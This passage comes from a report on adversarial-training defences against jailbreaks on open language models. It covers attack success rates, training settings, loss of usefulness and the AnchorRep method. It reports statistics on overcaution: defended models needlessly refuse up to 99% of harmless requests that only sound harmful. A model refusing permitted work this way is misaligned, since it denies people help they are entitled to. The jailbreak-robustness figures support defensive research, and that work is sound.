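The plateau applies to attack success, not usefulness, and other choices mattered a lot. The researchers stopped training Qwen after 30 steps because it began to lose usefulness after that. They trained Mistral for only 8 steps, and 33% of plain harmful requests still succeeded, down from 79%. Training on shuffled or reversed labels could also bring the attack success rate close to zero, but it severely damaged the model, so a low rate can indicate damage as well as robustness.

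Needless refusals also rose. The original Qwen refused 53% of a difficult set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the personality-trained model refused 66%, and a model trained with standard LAT refused 99%. Merzouk and colleagues chose two trained models with similarly low attack success rates for this comparison.

Results from AnchorRep suggest a narrower range of workable settings. AnchorRep is a related defence rather than a form of adversarial training, because it uses no attacks during training. It pushes the model's activations for harmful requests away from those of a separate frozen model. At full strength, this push alone garbled answers to harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues added up to four more loss terms to prevent this and found that removing any component upset the balance. For each defended model, they also separately chose the frozen model and the requests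 to which the push applies.

These findings are compatible, because attack success can be insensitive to the radius while usefulness still depends on the training length, the data and the balance of the loss terms. Testing whether settings transfer would require measuring both on every new model, and Merzouk and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on only one.

All these experiments used open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training methods need access to a model's weights and gradients, so outside researchers can't run them on models that companies offer only as a service. For those models, evidence about the radius, attack steps and data mix has to come from the developers.
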